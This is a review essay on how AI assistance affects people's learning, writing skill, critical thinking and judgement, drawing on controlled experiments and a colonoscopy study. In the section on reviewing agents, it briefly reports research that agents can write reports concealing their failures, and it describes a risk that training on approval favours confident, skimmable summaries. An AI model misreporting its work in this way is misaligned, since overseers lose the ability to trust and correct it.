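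Practising alone was also a weak alternative, since a day later people who had done it did no better than people who had skipped practice (a difference of 0.05, well within chance). Those who practised alone had spent about four minutes rewriting a letter. They received one suggestion from GPT-4o for improving it but never saw a good version. The experiment shows that AI can work better than unproductive practice, but not that it works better than a term of writing and revising with a teacher.

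### Learning from a good example

Lira and colleagues argue that learning depends on the quality of the material as well as on effort, so people can put in less effort with AI and still end up more skilled. They think the tool helped here by providing a good example. The advice to "design for easy navigation" is vague until someone sees a dense paragraph about an applicant's strengths turned into a short list.

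A further experiment with another 2,003 people tested this idea by replacing the group that skipped practice with a group that only looked at an AI-rewritten letter. This group could not edit the letter and was not told that AI had written it. They spent about three minutes less than people who practised alone, yet did as well in the later test as people who had used the tool. Being able to write with AI apparently added nothing to the benefit of reading a good example.

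A teacher could therefore probably get much of this benefit by handing out a well-written model letter. AI still has an advantage because it can tailor the example to the letter a learner is working on. People who searched Google for examples and tips learned less, perhaps because the examples they found were worse or harder to apply. The editors also rewrote each participant's letter, but their versions followed the five principles less closely than the tool's, which may explain why the participants they helped scored slightly lower on those principles.

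The mechanism may not carry over to other skills. Lira and colleagues note that people can see the principles behind a letter by reading the finished version, but often cannot tell how to solve a maths or programming problem from its final answer. The developers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, for instance, could get working code without learning how the library worked.

### Carry-over between workplace tasks

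Lira's participants had just had a lesson and were tested on the same kind of writing they had practised. At work, people more often use AI to finish one task and then move on to another. Wu and colleagues (not the team that ran the logic puzzles) studied this in four experiments with more than 3,500 people, published in *Scientific Reports*. The tasks included a Facebook post, an email and a performance review of a subordinate (Fortune, 2025). Some participants used ChatGPT for the first task and then did a second one without it.

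Dataconomy (2025) reports that people wrote more engaging posts, longer reports and warmer emails when they used AI for the first task. On the next task, which they did alone, they did no better than people who had never used it, and in some cases slightly worse. Experiments of this size would probably have detected a benefit as large as the one from Lira's tool.

People who moved from AI to working alone also reported more control, but 11% less *intrinsic motivation* (interest in a task for its own sake) and 20% more boredom. This gives some support to Liu and colleagues' suggestion that ordinary work feels tiresome after watching AI do it quickly. However, these are people's own ratings straight after the switch. Being bored by the next email also doesn't mean that someone has become a worse writer, and quality on the second task fell only slightly, if at all.

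### Do AI-assisted texts become more alike?

When many people ask the same model for help with similar tasks, they may get similar ideas and phrasing. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, a study of how people and AI can divide creative work, advises organisations that want varied writing to keep people heavily involved, or to train and prompt their AI systems to produce more varied outputs. It also warns that giving people a passive role in the early creative stages can lower the quality of the work, and that stronger writers may suffer more from being left out.

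Kosmyna and colleagues compared the names, short phrases and topics in the essays from their study and found that essays resembled one another within all three groups, including the one without tools. Resemblance alone is therefore not a sign of AI use. Some comparisons on individual topics used only two to four essays per group, which is too few to reveal a stable pattern.

The essay study's fourth session is too small, and lacks the comparison group needed, to show whether any similarity between texts persists after people stop using the AI. A test that takes the AI away could settle this if it measured how much the texts within each group vary. Lira's experiments suggest one way similarity could persist. People who had seen the AI's version followed the same five principles more closely a day later, so their letters probably also became more alike in length and layout. This similarity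 may be harmless in cover letters, where recruiters want to find the facts quickly, but it would be a loss in fiction or in a classroom debate.

### Reconciling the results

None of these experiments compared the settings directly, so any explanation of why the results differ is an inference. Some of the results seem to conflict because the experiments measured different outcomes. A person who can't quote a letter that AI wrote may still write a better one the next day, because that depends on having picked up a few general rules rather than on remembering particular sentences.

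The instructions probably matter as well. Lira's participants had just learned five rules, and the tool showed them those rules applied to the letter in front of them. Participants in the workplace experiments were completing assignments, so they may have seen equally good writing from ChatGPT without any particular reason to study it. Time pressure could matter too. Some people in the essay study complained of too little time, and Stanković and colleagues suggest that this may have made them rely on the tools more.

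The result also depends on what the control group learns. In the fraction experiments, people working alone got useful practice that the AI group could skip by copying. In the cover letter experiments, people working alone never saw a good letter, while people using AI did. The same tool could therefore help students with poor teaching materials and hold back students with good ones.

How often people use AI may also matter, and Lira's participants used the tool only once, for a few minutes. A writer may learn more from the first good example than from the fiftieth, and by then the missed practice may matter more than what the example teaches. Lira and colleagues acknowledge that repeated use could bring diminishing or even negative returns.

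A single experiment could test several of these explanations. It would randomly vary whether people get a lesson, whether they see an AI example and how often they use the tool, then measure their recall and unaided writing weeks later. It could also vary when the AI writes a draft, since Kewenig and colleagues found signs of better recall three days later among people whose software prompted them to set goals and plan first.

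## Trials that keep the model and change the setting

Most of the experiments so far compared people who had AI with people who did not, in a single setting. When the AI group learned less, the cause could have been the model or the way the researchers had set it up. A more direct test is to give two groups the same model in different settings and a third group no AI. If only one AI group learns less than the group without AI, the difference between the two AI groups must come from the setting. Balepur and colleagues' comparison of two coding tools lacked a group without AI.

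### One model, two maths tutors

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports the best-known trial of this kind, which they ran at a large high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the paper in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students worked through practice problems, then took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

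The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three ways of practising. The control group had its textbook and notes. A second group also had a chat window running GPT-4, which was OpenAI's leading model at the time. A third group had the same chat window and model, but with hidden instructions designed to protect learning. The table shows the control group's average scores and the AI groups' estimated scores after adjusting for things like earlier grades.

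| | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 28% | 32% |
| GPT-4 as a chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| GPT-4 as a tutor | 65% | 32% |

Compared with the control group, the chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor by 127%. On the exam, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than the control group. The effect size was about −0.2 (confidence interval roughly −0.35 to −0.04), close to the estimate from Liu and colleagues' second fraction experiment. The tutor group did about as well as the control group, with a confidence interval of about −0.11 to 0.08, which is consistent with only a small loss or a small gain.

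The comparison between the two AI groups matters most for judging the effect of the setting, but it is less certain. The groups finished 5 percentage points apart on the exam. A rough calculation from the published standard errors, treating the two estimates as independent, gives a confidence interval of about 0 to 10 points. The trial is therefore good evidence that the setting made a difference, but the difference could be small.

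Students misjudged how the tools had affected their learning. Those in the chatbot group did not think they had learned less than the control group, and those in the tutor group thought they had done significantly better on the exam when they had not. Both tools also narrowed the gap between strong and weak students during practice, but Bastani and colleagues found no significant narrowing on the exam. Because the exam came at the end of the same session, nobody knows whether the chatbot group later caught up.

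### What the tutor's instructions changed

Both sets of instructions told GPT-4 to tutor the student. The chatbot's instructions also told it to follow the student's requests carefully, so a student who asked for an answer usually got one. The tutor's instructions told it never to give the full solution. It was to ask what the student had already tried, explain any mistake, and start with the smallest hint that might help. If a student typed in only the right answer, the tutor was to ask for an explanation.

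Teachers also wrote notes for each problem. One problem asks for the equation of the line that passes through (−2, 3) and is parallel to 2*x* − 3*y* + 5 = 0. The notes include the answer, 2*x* − 3*y* + 13 = 0, and the steps to reach it, beginning with the fact that parallel lines have the same slope, here 2/3. The teachers also warned that some students will take the slope to be 2 and explained how to respond.

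Unlike the chatbot, the tutor therefore withheld answers and had correct ones to work from. Having correct answers was an advantage in 2023. When the researchers asked the chatbot for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. The teachers' notes probably explain much of the tutor's large lead in practice scores.

Bastani and colleagues argue that the chatbot group did worse on the exam because students copied the chatbot's answers, not because wrong answers misled them. If its faulty reasoning had misled students, they should have done especially badly on exam problems similar to the practice problems where it often reasoned wrongly, but the researchers found no clear sign of this. The chatbot's arithmetic errors also lowered practice marks about as much as its reasoning errors did, even though students should have found arithmetic errors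 easier to catch, which suggests that many were not reading the solutions. Their most common message was "What is the answer?", while students with the tutor sent more messages per problem and spent 13% more time with it. The argument is convincing, but settling the question would require another group whose chatbot gave correct solutions on request.

GPT-4 is now several generations old. A current model would solve nearly all of these problems, so the teachers' solutions would matter less and students who copied from the model would get much higher practice scores. They might still do worse on the exam, since the model's errors do not seem to have caused most of the loss. A meta-analysis, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, found no significant difference in learning between studies that used ChatGPT-3.5 and those that used ChatGPT-4. This is weak reassurance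 about newer models, because both versions are old and the studies differed in many other ways.

### Tutoring that raised unaided scores

The Turkish tutor prevented a loss but didn't produce a gain. Some other trials have found gains, but results are mixed. *Course design in the age of AI* (Davies, 2026) cites two studies from 2026. In one, by Chung and colleagues, personalised AI tutoring raised scores on exams taken without AI. The other, by Huntington-Klein, found no effect of AI access on high-school test scores.

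Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, randomly assigned 274 people to practise algebra or statistics with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors, or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints. The scores of the two groups with hints did not differ significantly, but a study of this size could miss a moderate difference, so the evidence for equivalence is weaker than the title suggests.

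Even an ordinary chatbot can help people learn in the right setting. When undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic in supervised sessions and wrote an essay about it, those who could use off-the-shelf AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a knowledge test taken without AI, and the gain persisted a week later. More of them used AI to explain difficult concepts (44%) than to draft their answers (16%). The students in Turkey had a similar tool but mostly asked it for answers, possibly because their graded exercises had short answers that were easy to copy.

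In the hint experiment and the undergraduate one, the AI mostly explained things and left people some of the thinking. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, on AI mentoring for disadvantaged students, describes a stricter version of this approach, in which the mentoring focused on strategy and reflection and the AI was not allowed to supply answers. The paper suggests that the educational value of AI may depend less on the model than on the teaching design and rules around it. The Turkish trial supports that view with respect to harm, but gives no evidence that good instructions alone will make students learn more than they would from a textbook.

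Withholding answers is not always the best approach, either. Lira and colleagues' participants learned from seeing a finished cover letter.

Several researchers have tried the simpler rule of letting people start alone and bringing in the AI later. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) cites work in mathematics by Kumar and colleagues in which AI explanations improved test scores most when students had attempted the problems first. Kewenig and colleagues cite an experiment that required students to come up with ideas before consulting a model. Those students did no better at first but gained the most on a later task without AI.

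### Ten minutes or thirty

Microsoft's review of classroom evidence, *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), reports that general-purpose chatbots can harm critical thinking when students use them without guidance. Zhi and colleagues tested whether the harm depends on when people get the AI and how long they have for the task.

The 393 participants, recruited through Prolific, played members of a city council. A company had contaminated the local water and offered to pay towards the clean-up if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants read seven documents of varying relevance and reliability, including a leaked cost estimate and a campaign pamphlet, and wrote an essay explaining whether to accept. They had either 10 or 30 minutes. Some could use a chatbot running GPT-4o for the first third of that time, some for the last third and some throughout, while others had no AI.

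Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each judgement of a document's reliability, and lost points for errors and repetition. Afterwards, without AI or the documents, participants summarised as many of the seven documents as they could remember.

| | AI for first third | AI throughout | AI for last third | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay points, 10 minutes | 3.8 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
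| Essay points, 30 minutes | 4.5 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Documents recalled, 10 minutes | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Documents recalled, 30 minutes | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

With 10 minutes, people who had AI from the start wrote better essays than people who got it only for the last few minutes. Many in the late group said they could not make good use of it. With 30 minutes, the order reversed. The overall reversal is statistically solid, but some of the comparisons between groups are not. Zhi and colleagues write in their abstract that early access "impaired" performance when people had enough time, yet no two groups with 30 minutes differed significantly in their essay scores. With 10 minutes, neither group that began with AI clearly outscored the people without it.

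The extra 20 minutes had a clearer effect, adding 3.9 points for people who got AI late and 3.0 for those who never had it, but only 1.2 for those who had it throughout. People who had AI for the first 10 minutes of 30 then worked alone for 20 minutes, as long as those who got it late did. But they scored only 0.7 points more than people who had AI at the start of a 10-minute task, and their essays contained hardly any more arguments that the AI had not given them. They may have settled on the AI's view of the case and stopped looking for other arguments.

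The essays were mostly written with AI help, so the recall scores are a better measure of what people learned. Among people given 30 minutes, those with constant access to AI remembered a third fewer documents than those without it, a significant difference. This shows that they learned less about the case, but not that they became worse at critical thinking.

People who wrote alone for 20 minutes and then consulted the AI produced as many arguments as people who worked without it, but their essays were significantly less one-sided. Eight of them had argued only against the company's offer, and they used the last 10 minutes to add an average of about two arguments in its favour. A manager who wants a considered decision might therefore ask staff to form a view before consulting the model, unless the deadline is very short, in which case this rule would produce worse work. Participants rated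 their own critical thinking about the same in every group, so a survey would not have shown which arrangement worked best.

### Making people plan before they delegate

People can also have AI from the start but be required to do some thinking before it writes anything. In October 2026 Kewenig and colleagues, all at Microsoft Research, reported a trial of software built on this idea. In the trial, 297 knowledge workers each wrote two short briefs with GPT-5.3, one advising a city on a four-day working week and one advising a company on hybrid work. For the first brief, half had to fill in two panels before the AI produced a draft. In one panel they entered their message, intended reader and desired outcome. The other offered ways to analyse the problem and structure the text. The rest used an ordinary chat window beside a document. Everyone used the ordinary chat window for the second brief.

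Planning improved the first brief by 0.29 standard deviations. The people who had used the panels still did better on the second brief, by 0.21 standard deviations, when they no longer had them. Their instructions to the AI were also clearer and better organised, scoring an average of 14.4 out of 39, compared with 11.1 for the others. An AI model marked all the briefs, and its marks agreed only moderately with those of human raters, who read a sample and found a larger benefit. Some of that difference may be due to layout, since the planners' briefs had more headings and the AI marked versions without formatting.

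The planners spent about 28 minutes on the first brief, compared with about 16 for the others. They also found the work more demanding, felt less in control, and rated the AI about a third of a point less helpful on a five-point scale. The differences in time and in how demanding the work felt had disappeared by the second brief.

Everyone had AI for both briefs, so the trial did not test whether planners would write better without it. The trial may have improved their skill at directing a model, but only over the minutes between one task and the next. A follow-up three days later gave weak evidence of a further effect. When asked about the first brief, 65% of the planners who replied could name the topic of a brief they had written, compared with 46% of the others. But the question was very easy, only about half of the participants replied, and the plausible effects range from slight to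 enormous.

Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026) make a similar recommendation in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, based on an economic model. They suggest adding some friction to AI tools so that people keep making an effort and maintain their skills.

### Whether people would choose the harder setting

The students in Turkey could not switch their tutor off, and the knowledge workers could not skip the planning panels, but most people outside a trial can avoid such features. In July 2025 OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT that guides students with questions and hints, and students can turn it on and off. According to *AI at School*, an article about study mode, building an AI tutor in most cases means giving an existing model a long extra prompt that stops it from answering immediately. Study mode is therefore much like the Turkish tutor, but without the teachers' notes and the supervision.

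A trial of an optional mode has to measure how much people use it as well as what it does for them. Suppose a hint mode prevented the whole 17% exam loss seen in Turkey, but students used it for only one homework session in five. If the sessions were otherwise alike, the average loss would fall only to about 14%. It would fall even less if the students who turned the mode on were mainly those who would have asked for hints anyway. To measure both use and effect, researchers could randomly assign students to an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot with an optional study mode, or one where the mode is always on, and then test everyone without AI.

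The trials so far give some reason to expect low use. In the second fraction experiment, most people with the assistant said they mainly asked it for answers. In the planning trial, 40% of the workers pasted at least half of the task's summary or description into a prompt for the second brief, even though the best briefs could win a bonus. Kewenig and colleagues expect people who have the choice to decline a tool that feels less helpful, because its benefit appears only after the work is done.

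An optional mode also has to be good enough to justify the effort. Bastani says in *AI at School* that she has yet to find an "actually good" chatbot designed for learning, and that most studies show negative or negligible effects. A school could make a hint mode the default on its own accounts, but students could still open an ordinary chatbot on their phones. Which one they use would depend partly on what the school rewards.

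### Grades when students can delegate

In the Turkish trial, practice scores counted towards final grades, so a student who copied an answer from the chatbot earned more marks than one who struggled and got stuck. The trial did not vary the grading, so it cannot show how much this incentive mattered. Davies, an economist at Stanford, studies the incentive with a mathematical model of a course.

A student faces a series of tasks, and for each one he can either work or delegate to AI. If he works, he combines effort *x* with the skill *s* he already has:

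output = *x*^η × *s*^(1 − η)

The number η (eta) is between 0 and 1 and describes the task. A drill such as differentiating a list of polynomials with a given rule has a high η, so output depends mainly on effort. Choosing a method for an open problem has a low η, so output depends mainly on skill. Effort is unpleasant, and the student's payoff from working is

π × output − *x*²/2

where π is how much he cares about output, for example because it determines his grade. If he delegates, he gets π times the AI's output at no cost. He ignores the future, so he picks whichever payoff is higher. His skill grows in proportion to his effort, and delegating teaches him nothing.

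A student with *s* = 1 and π = 1 is given a pure drill (η = 1). If he works, his best effort is 1, which produces an output of 1 and leaves a payoff of 0.5 after subtracting the burden of the effort. An AI that produces only 0.55 is much worse at the task, but delegating gives him a payoff of 0.55 with no effort, so he delegates. The teacher can get him to work by making the task rely more on the skill he already has. At η = 0.64, his payoff from working rises just above 0.55, and he works with an effort of about 0.72. He then learns only about 72% of what the drill would have taught him without AI. If the AI improves to 0.59, the teacher has to lower η to about 0.51, and the student's effort falls to about 0.64.

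Davies shows that when students have no AI, a teacher planning a whole course should begin with drills and move gradually towards open problems. When students can delegate to AI, the early tasks have to rely more on skill than would be ideal. The course can then use more drills as students improve, before moving towards open problems again. Students gain less overall when the AI is better and when they start with less skill. In an extended version, AI can also make a student's own effort more productive. Better AI then helps skilled students learn faster, because they use it to get more out of their work, but slows weaker students' learning, because they use it to avoid the work.

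The teacher in the model can redesign tasks but cannot change the rewards, because π is fixed. Raising π in the example shows what heavier grading might do. At 1.2, the drill is worth 0.72 to the student and delegating is worth 0.66, so he does the work himself. This helps only because his own output is higher than the AI's. Real marks have a ceiling, and once an AI reaches it, a student's own work cannot earn more than a copied answer. Davies cites a related model by Adilov and Cline in which the possibility of cheating with AI prevents teachers from using high grade boundaries to motivate students. Employers who pay for output face a similar problem.

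The model describes incentives and is not evidence about actual classrooms. It assumes that the AI performs equally well on every kind of task, and it ignores that real students care somewhat about next month's exam. But it does identify students whom better tasks won't stop from delegating. With *s* = 0.3 and π = 1, no task gives the student a payoff above 0.5 for working, so he delegates everything when the AI's output is 0.55. For a beginner like this, the teacher has to make delegating less attractive, either by having students practise in class without devices or by giving them an AI that won't give the answer.

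## Experiments in which the AI is wrong

Someone who does well on a withdrawal test, where they have to work out answers alone, may still accept a bad answer from an AI if they only check whether it looks plausible. Liu and colleagues' assistant had the correct solutions, and the AI in the logic puzzles was always right, so neither experiment could show how people handle an AI's mistakes. Other researchers have deliberately given people wrong answers.

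### Two ways to misjudge an answer

People can follow wrong advice, which is called overreliance, or reject right advice. Suppose two reviewers, Ana and Ben, each check 100 answers from the same model, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong.

| | Right answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 78 | 2 | 14 | 6 |
| Ben | 60 | 20 | 4 | 16 |

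Ana followed 14 of the 20 wrong answers (70%) and rejected 2 of the 80 right ones (2.5%). Ben followed 20% of the wrong answers and rejected 25% of the right ones.

A reviewer's total number of mistakes depends partly on how often the model is wrong. Ana made 16 mistakes and Ben made 24, but if the model had been wrong half the time and each had made mistakes at the same rates on right and wrong answers, Ana would have made about 36 and Ben about 23. The total also gives every mistake equal weight. If the answers were drug doses, accepting 14 wrong ones would do far more harm than sending 20 right ones back for another check.

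*Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), a review of how people and AI work together, describes how some people approve fluent, confident output without checking it, while others reject an accurate system after seeing it fail once.

### Consultants and a misleading case

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known experiment with a misleading task, which dates from 2023. The researchers randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to do realistic tasks without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in writing prompts.

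About half the consultants developed a new shoe for a neglected market, in 18 tasks that ranged from brainstorming to writing a press release. GPT-4 was good at this kind of work. Consultants who had it completed 12.2% more of the tasks and worked 25.1% faster than those without it, and human graders scored their answers about 32% higher.

The other 373 consultants advised a fictional chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers had designed this case to mislead GPT-4. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interview notes contained details that changed the conclusion. According to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), GPT-4 handled the figures correctly but missed the details in the interviews.

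| | Chose the right brand | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 min |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 min |
| GPT-4 with training | 60% | 26 min |

Taken together, the consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than those without it. Because the assignment was random, about 84% of them would probably have found the right brand without AI. Roughly one in five therefore lost a correct answer they could have reached, and a withdrawal test would not have detected this loss.

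The training may have made things worse, although chance could explain the gap between the two AI groups. The same training improved the consultants' work on the shoe, so it apparently taught them to use the model more effectively but not when to doubt it.

Graders who did not know the right answer also scored each recommendation's coherence from 1 to 10. Wrong recommendations written with AI scored roughly 1.4 to 1.8 points higher than wrong ones written without it. A manager who judges a proposal by how well it is argued might therefore be more likely to approve a mistaken one if AI helped write it.

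The consultants had incentives to try hard. The researchers told supervisors who was in the top 20%, and the bottom 5% lost a form of recognition that counted towards their bonus. These incentives did not prevent the drop in performance, but the experiment can't show what difference they made because everyone had them.

The 19-point loss comes from a single case that the researchers chose because GPT-4 would struggle with it, so it does not show how often AI misleads consultants in ordinary work. Dell'Acqua and colleagues point out that a new model may be able to do any such task. A current model might well find the clue. The result is an outdated measure of what models can do, but it is still good evidence that skilled people can give up a right answer for a wrong one.

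### Planted errors

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, controlled when the AI was wrong. Across three experiments, 1,372 people answered seven questions designed to tempt them into a quick mistake. In a well-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult an assistant running GPT-4o. For each question, hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

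The first experiment had 359 participants, and those with the assistant consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People without the assistant got 46% of the questions right. People with it got 71% right when its answer was correct and 32% when its answer was wrong, including questions on which they didn't consult it. They were also more confident than people without it, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

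Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The 80% figure overstates the harm, because many people would have given the planted answer anyway. The fall in accuracy from 46% to 32% is a better measure. If the assistant made no difference on questions where people didn't open it, accuracy fell by about 27 points on the questions where they did. On this rough calculation, only about a third of the people who followed a wrong answer would otherwise have been right. Following a wrong answer also doesn't prove that someone stopped thinking, since some people may have read the explanation carefully and found it convincing.

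Overall, people who had the assistant scored about 51%, averaged over its right and wrong answers, compared with 46% for people working alone, because the questions were hard and the assistant was right half the time. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible. However, people were poor at telling the assistant's right answers from its wrong ones, following 93% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones.

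People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong answers, and people who did better on a short reasoning test were less likely to. The researchers asked people about trust after the questions, so the trust they reported may partly reflect how they had just used the assistant.

### Time limits, pay and feedback

The other two experiments tested whether the setting changes people's judgement. One limited some participants to 30 seconds per question, and the other gave some participants both pay for accuracy and immediate feedback. The table shows what people did when they consulted the assistant.

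| | Followed wrong answers | Rejected right answers |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 80% | 7% |
| No time limit | 75% | 20% |
| 30 seconds per question | 72% | 33% |
| No pay for accuracy or feedback | 80% | 12% |
| Pay for accuracy and feedback | 58% | 8% |

The time limit lowered accuracy, and it seems to have done so mainly by leaving people less able to find the right answer after rejecting a wrong one. It did not clearly make them more likely to follow wrong answers. When Shaw and Nave pooled all three experiments, people with a time limit rejected a wrong answer and then found the right one only 6% of the time, compared with about 18% without a limit. In another 14% of cases, those with a limit rejected the wrong answer but still got the question wrong. Some of the people who appear to have rejected right answers had probably just run out of time.

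In the last experiment, which had 450 participants, some earned 20 cents and an entry into a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each question whether they had been right. They followed fewer of the assistant's wrong answers and rejected fewer of its right ones than participants who got neither the payments nor the feedback. General suspicion of the assistant cannot fully explain this, because it would have led them to reject more right answers. This is good evidence that people's judgement of AI depends partly on the setting.

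Even so, people with pay and feedback followed more than half of the wrong answers. On the one question that everyone answered without the assistant, they were right 64% of the time, compared with 42% for people without pay or feedback. When the assistant was wrong, people with pay and feedback scored 46%, about 19 points lower, and the others scored 31%, about 12 points lower. The difference between these falls could be chance, but there is no sign that pay and feedback reduced how much wrong advice lowered people's scores.

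The experiment can't show whether the pay or the feedback helped, because the same people received both. Pay gives people a reason to check, while feedback shows them how unreliable the assistant is. The consultants' career incentives did not protect them from the AI's errors, which might suggest that pay is not enough on its own, but the two studies are too different for a firm comparison. An employer can easily reward accuracy, but immediate feedback is harder to provide because a consultant may not learn for years, if ever, that a brand was a bad choice.

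More effort also won't correct every kind of mistake. A careful person could still count the same evidence twice, a mistake that Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) analyse in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. Suppose 10% of a doctor's patients have a disease, and a test result makes the odds of disease six times higher. The patient's chance of having it rises to 40%. An AI that has seen the same result also points to the disease. If the doctor treats this as new evidence and multiplies the odds by six again, the chance appears to be 80%. A doctor who treats patients whose chance of disease is above 50% would then treat this one by mistake.

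In this model, the benefit of AI advice is the value of what it adds to the person's own information, minus the loss from using the advice badly. When the AI and the person share a moderate amount of evidence, advice from a weak AI makes decisions worse, while advice from a strong one improves them. When they share most of it, it is always best for either the person or the AI to decide alone. The result is theoretical and assumes that people make this particular mistake. If they do, telling them which evidence the AI has used may help more than paying them to be careful.

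### Fewer errors to find

Current models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4 did on many tasks, so reviewers see fewer mistakes. Someone who checks 50 answers a day will see about ten errors a day if the model is wrong one time in five, but about one every two days if it is wrong one time in a hundred. Reviewers of the more accurate model get less practice at recognising errors and have more reason to expect the next answer to be correct. Amin and colleagues cite work by Bansal and colleagues showing that making an AI more accurate can lower the joint performance of the person and the AI, because people rely on it too much.

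A more accurate model will still usually lead to fewer bad decisions. Ana let through 14 errors in 100 answers. If the model made only one error in 100, she would let through at most one, even if she stopped checking altogether. Less careful reviewing would outweigh that improvement only if the remaining errors did much more harm.

Rare errors also make judgement harder to measure. If one answer in a hundred is wrong, 1,000 ordinary answers give only about ten chances to see whether a reviewer catches a mistake. An employer who doesn't plant extra errors might take months to learn that a reviewer has stopped noticing them.

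### Reviewing the work of agents

An agent that carries out a whole task may be harder to supervise than a chatbot that answers one question, partly because its work is longer. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and errors are independent, about a third of 40-step tasks will contain at least one error, and the reviewer has to find it among 40 steps. When several agents work together, one agent's error can become part of another's input. Ahmed and colleagues note that this makes failures harder to detect and trace.

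The reviewer also tends to know less about how an agent reached its result. Someone who asks a chatbot about a contract has usually seen the contract, but someone supervising an agent may not have seen the files it read or the options it discarded. The agent's summary may not reliably provide this information. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that agents can produce reports that conceal failures, and they recommend checking summaries against the raw record of what the agent did.

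Supervisors may also get less practice at the work itself. In the Trio experiment, the group that had used AI fell furthest behind on questions about finding bugs, a skill people need when they review an agent's code.

Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, overseeing agents takes more attention than people can give, so people start approving actions without examining them. Over time, they also lose the knowledge and critical habits they would need to examine them properly. This is a position paper with no experiment of its own, and some steps in its argument have better evidence than others.

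Good experimental evidence supports the claim that people accept wrong suggestions, but the claim that agents overwhelm their supervisors relies more on people's own accounts of approving requests without much thought. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research by Dhanorkar and colleagues, in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Such shortcuts could let errors through, but observing them doesn't show how many errors people miss.

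The central claim, that long use of AI weakens the ability to oversee it, has less direct support. Part of the evidence comes from the essay study's brain recordings, which are hard to interpret. The paper also lists cognitive surrender among the patterns linked to sustained use, but Shaw and Nave tested people in a single short session.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train models on people's approval. If tired reviewers approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training could make such summaries more common and errors even harder to notice. There is evidence that people prefer models that agree with them, but Mitchell and colleagues present the full loop as a risk and do not claim to have observed it.

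They propose planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether reviewers catch them. This would also give reviewers practice and, if they were told the results, the prompt feedback that ordinary work rarely provides. They also recommend removing targets that reward sheer output and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from approving the work. The experiment with pay and feedback gives some reason to think better incentives would help, though its participants were checking short answers. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use data from such monitoring to judge staff as well as to improve oversight.

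### Does judgement get worse with use?

The consultant experiment and those by Shaw and Nave each measured how people responded to an AI during one brief period of use, so they don't show that people's judgement declines as they use AI. Shaw and Nave leave open whether people become less careful as a run of good answers builds their trust, or more careful as they learn where the model fails.

If an employer's ordinary records show that reviewers disagree with a model less often after six months, the reviewers may have stopped looking for errors, or the model may have improved. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could plant equally difficult errors at the start and again months later, and compare reviewers who used AI throughout with a randomly assigned group who did the same work without it.

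## Studies of professionals at work

Most of the experiments described so far lasted less than a day and used tasks the researchers had set. Studies of professionals follow people through months or years of their own work, with real patients and customers. But researchers usually have little control over the workplace. Employers seldom assign AI at random, and the patients, workload and staff can all change during a study.

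### Colonoscopy in Poland

The best-known evidence that AI erodes professional skill comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist guides a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI analyzed the camera's video and marked suspected growths on the screen.

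Four Polish centres introduced the AI tool in late 2021 as part of a larger trial. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so endoscopists could not save it for difficult patients. Budzyń and colleagues compared procedures done without AI in the three months before the introduction with procedures done on AI-off days in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

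The main outcome was the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma or cancer. The rate matters because patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. But it also depends on how many of the patients actually had adenomas, which nobody knows.

| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
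| Before the tool arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

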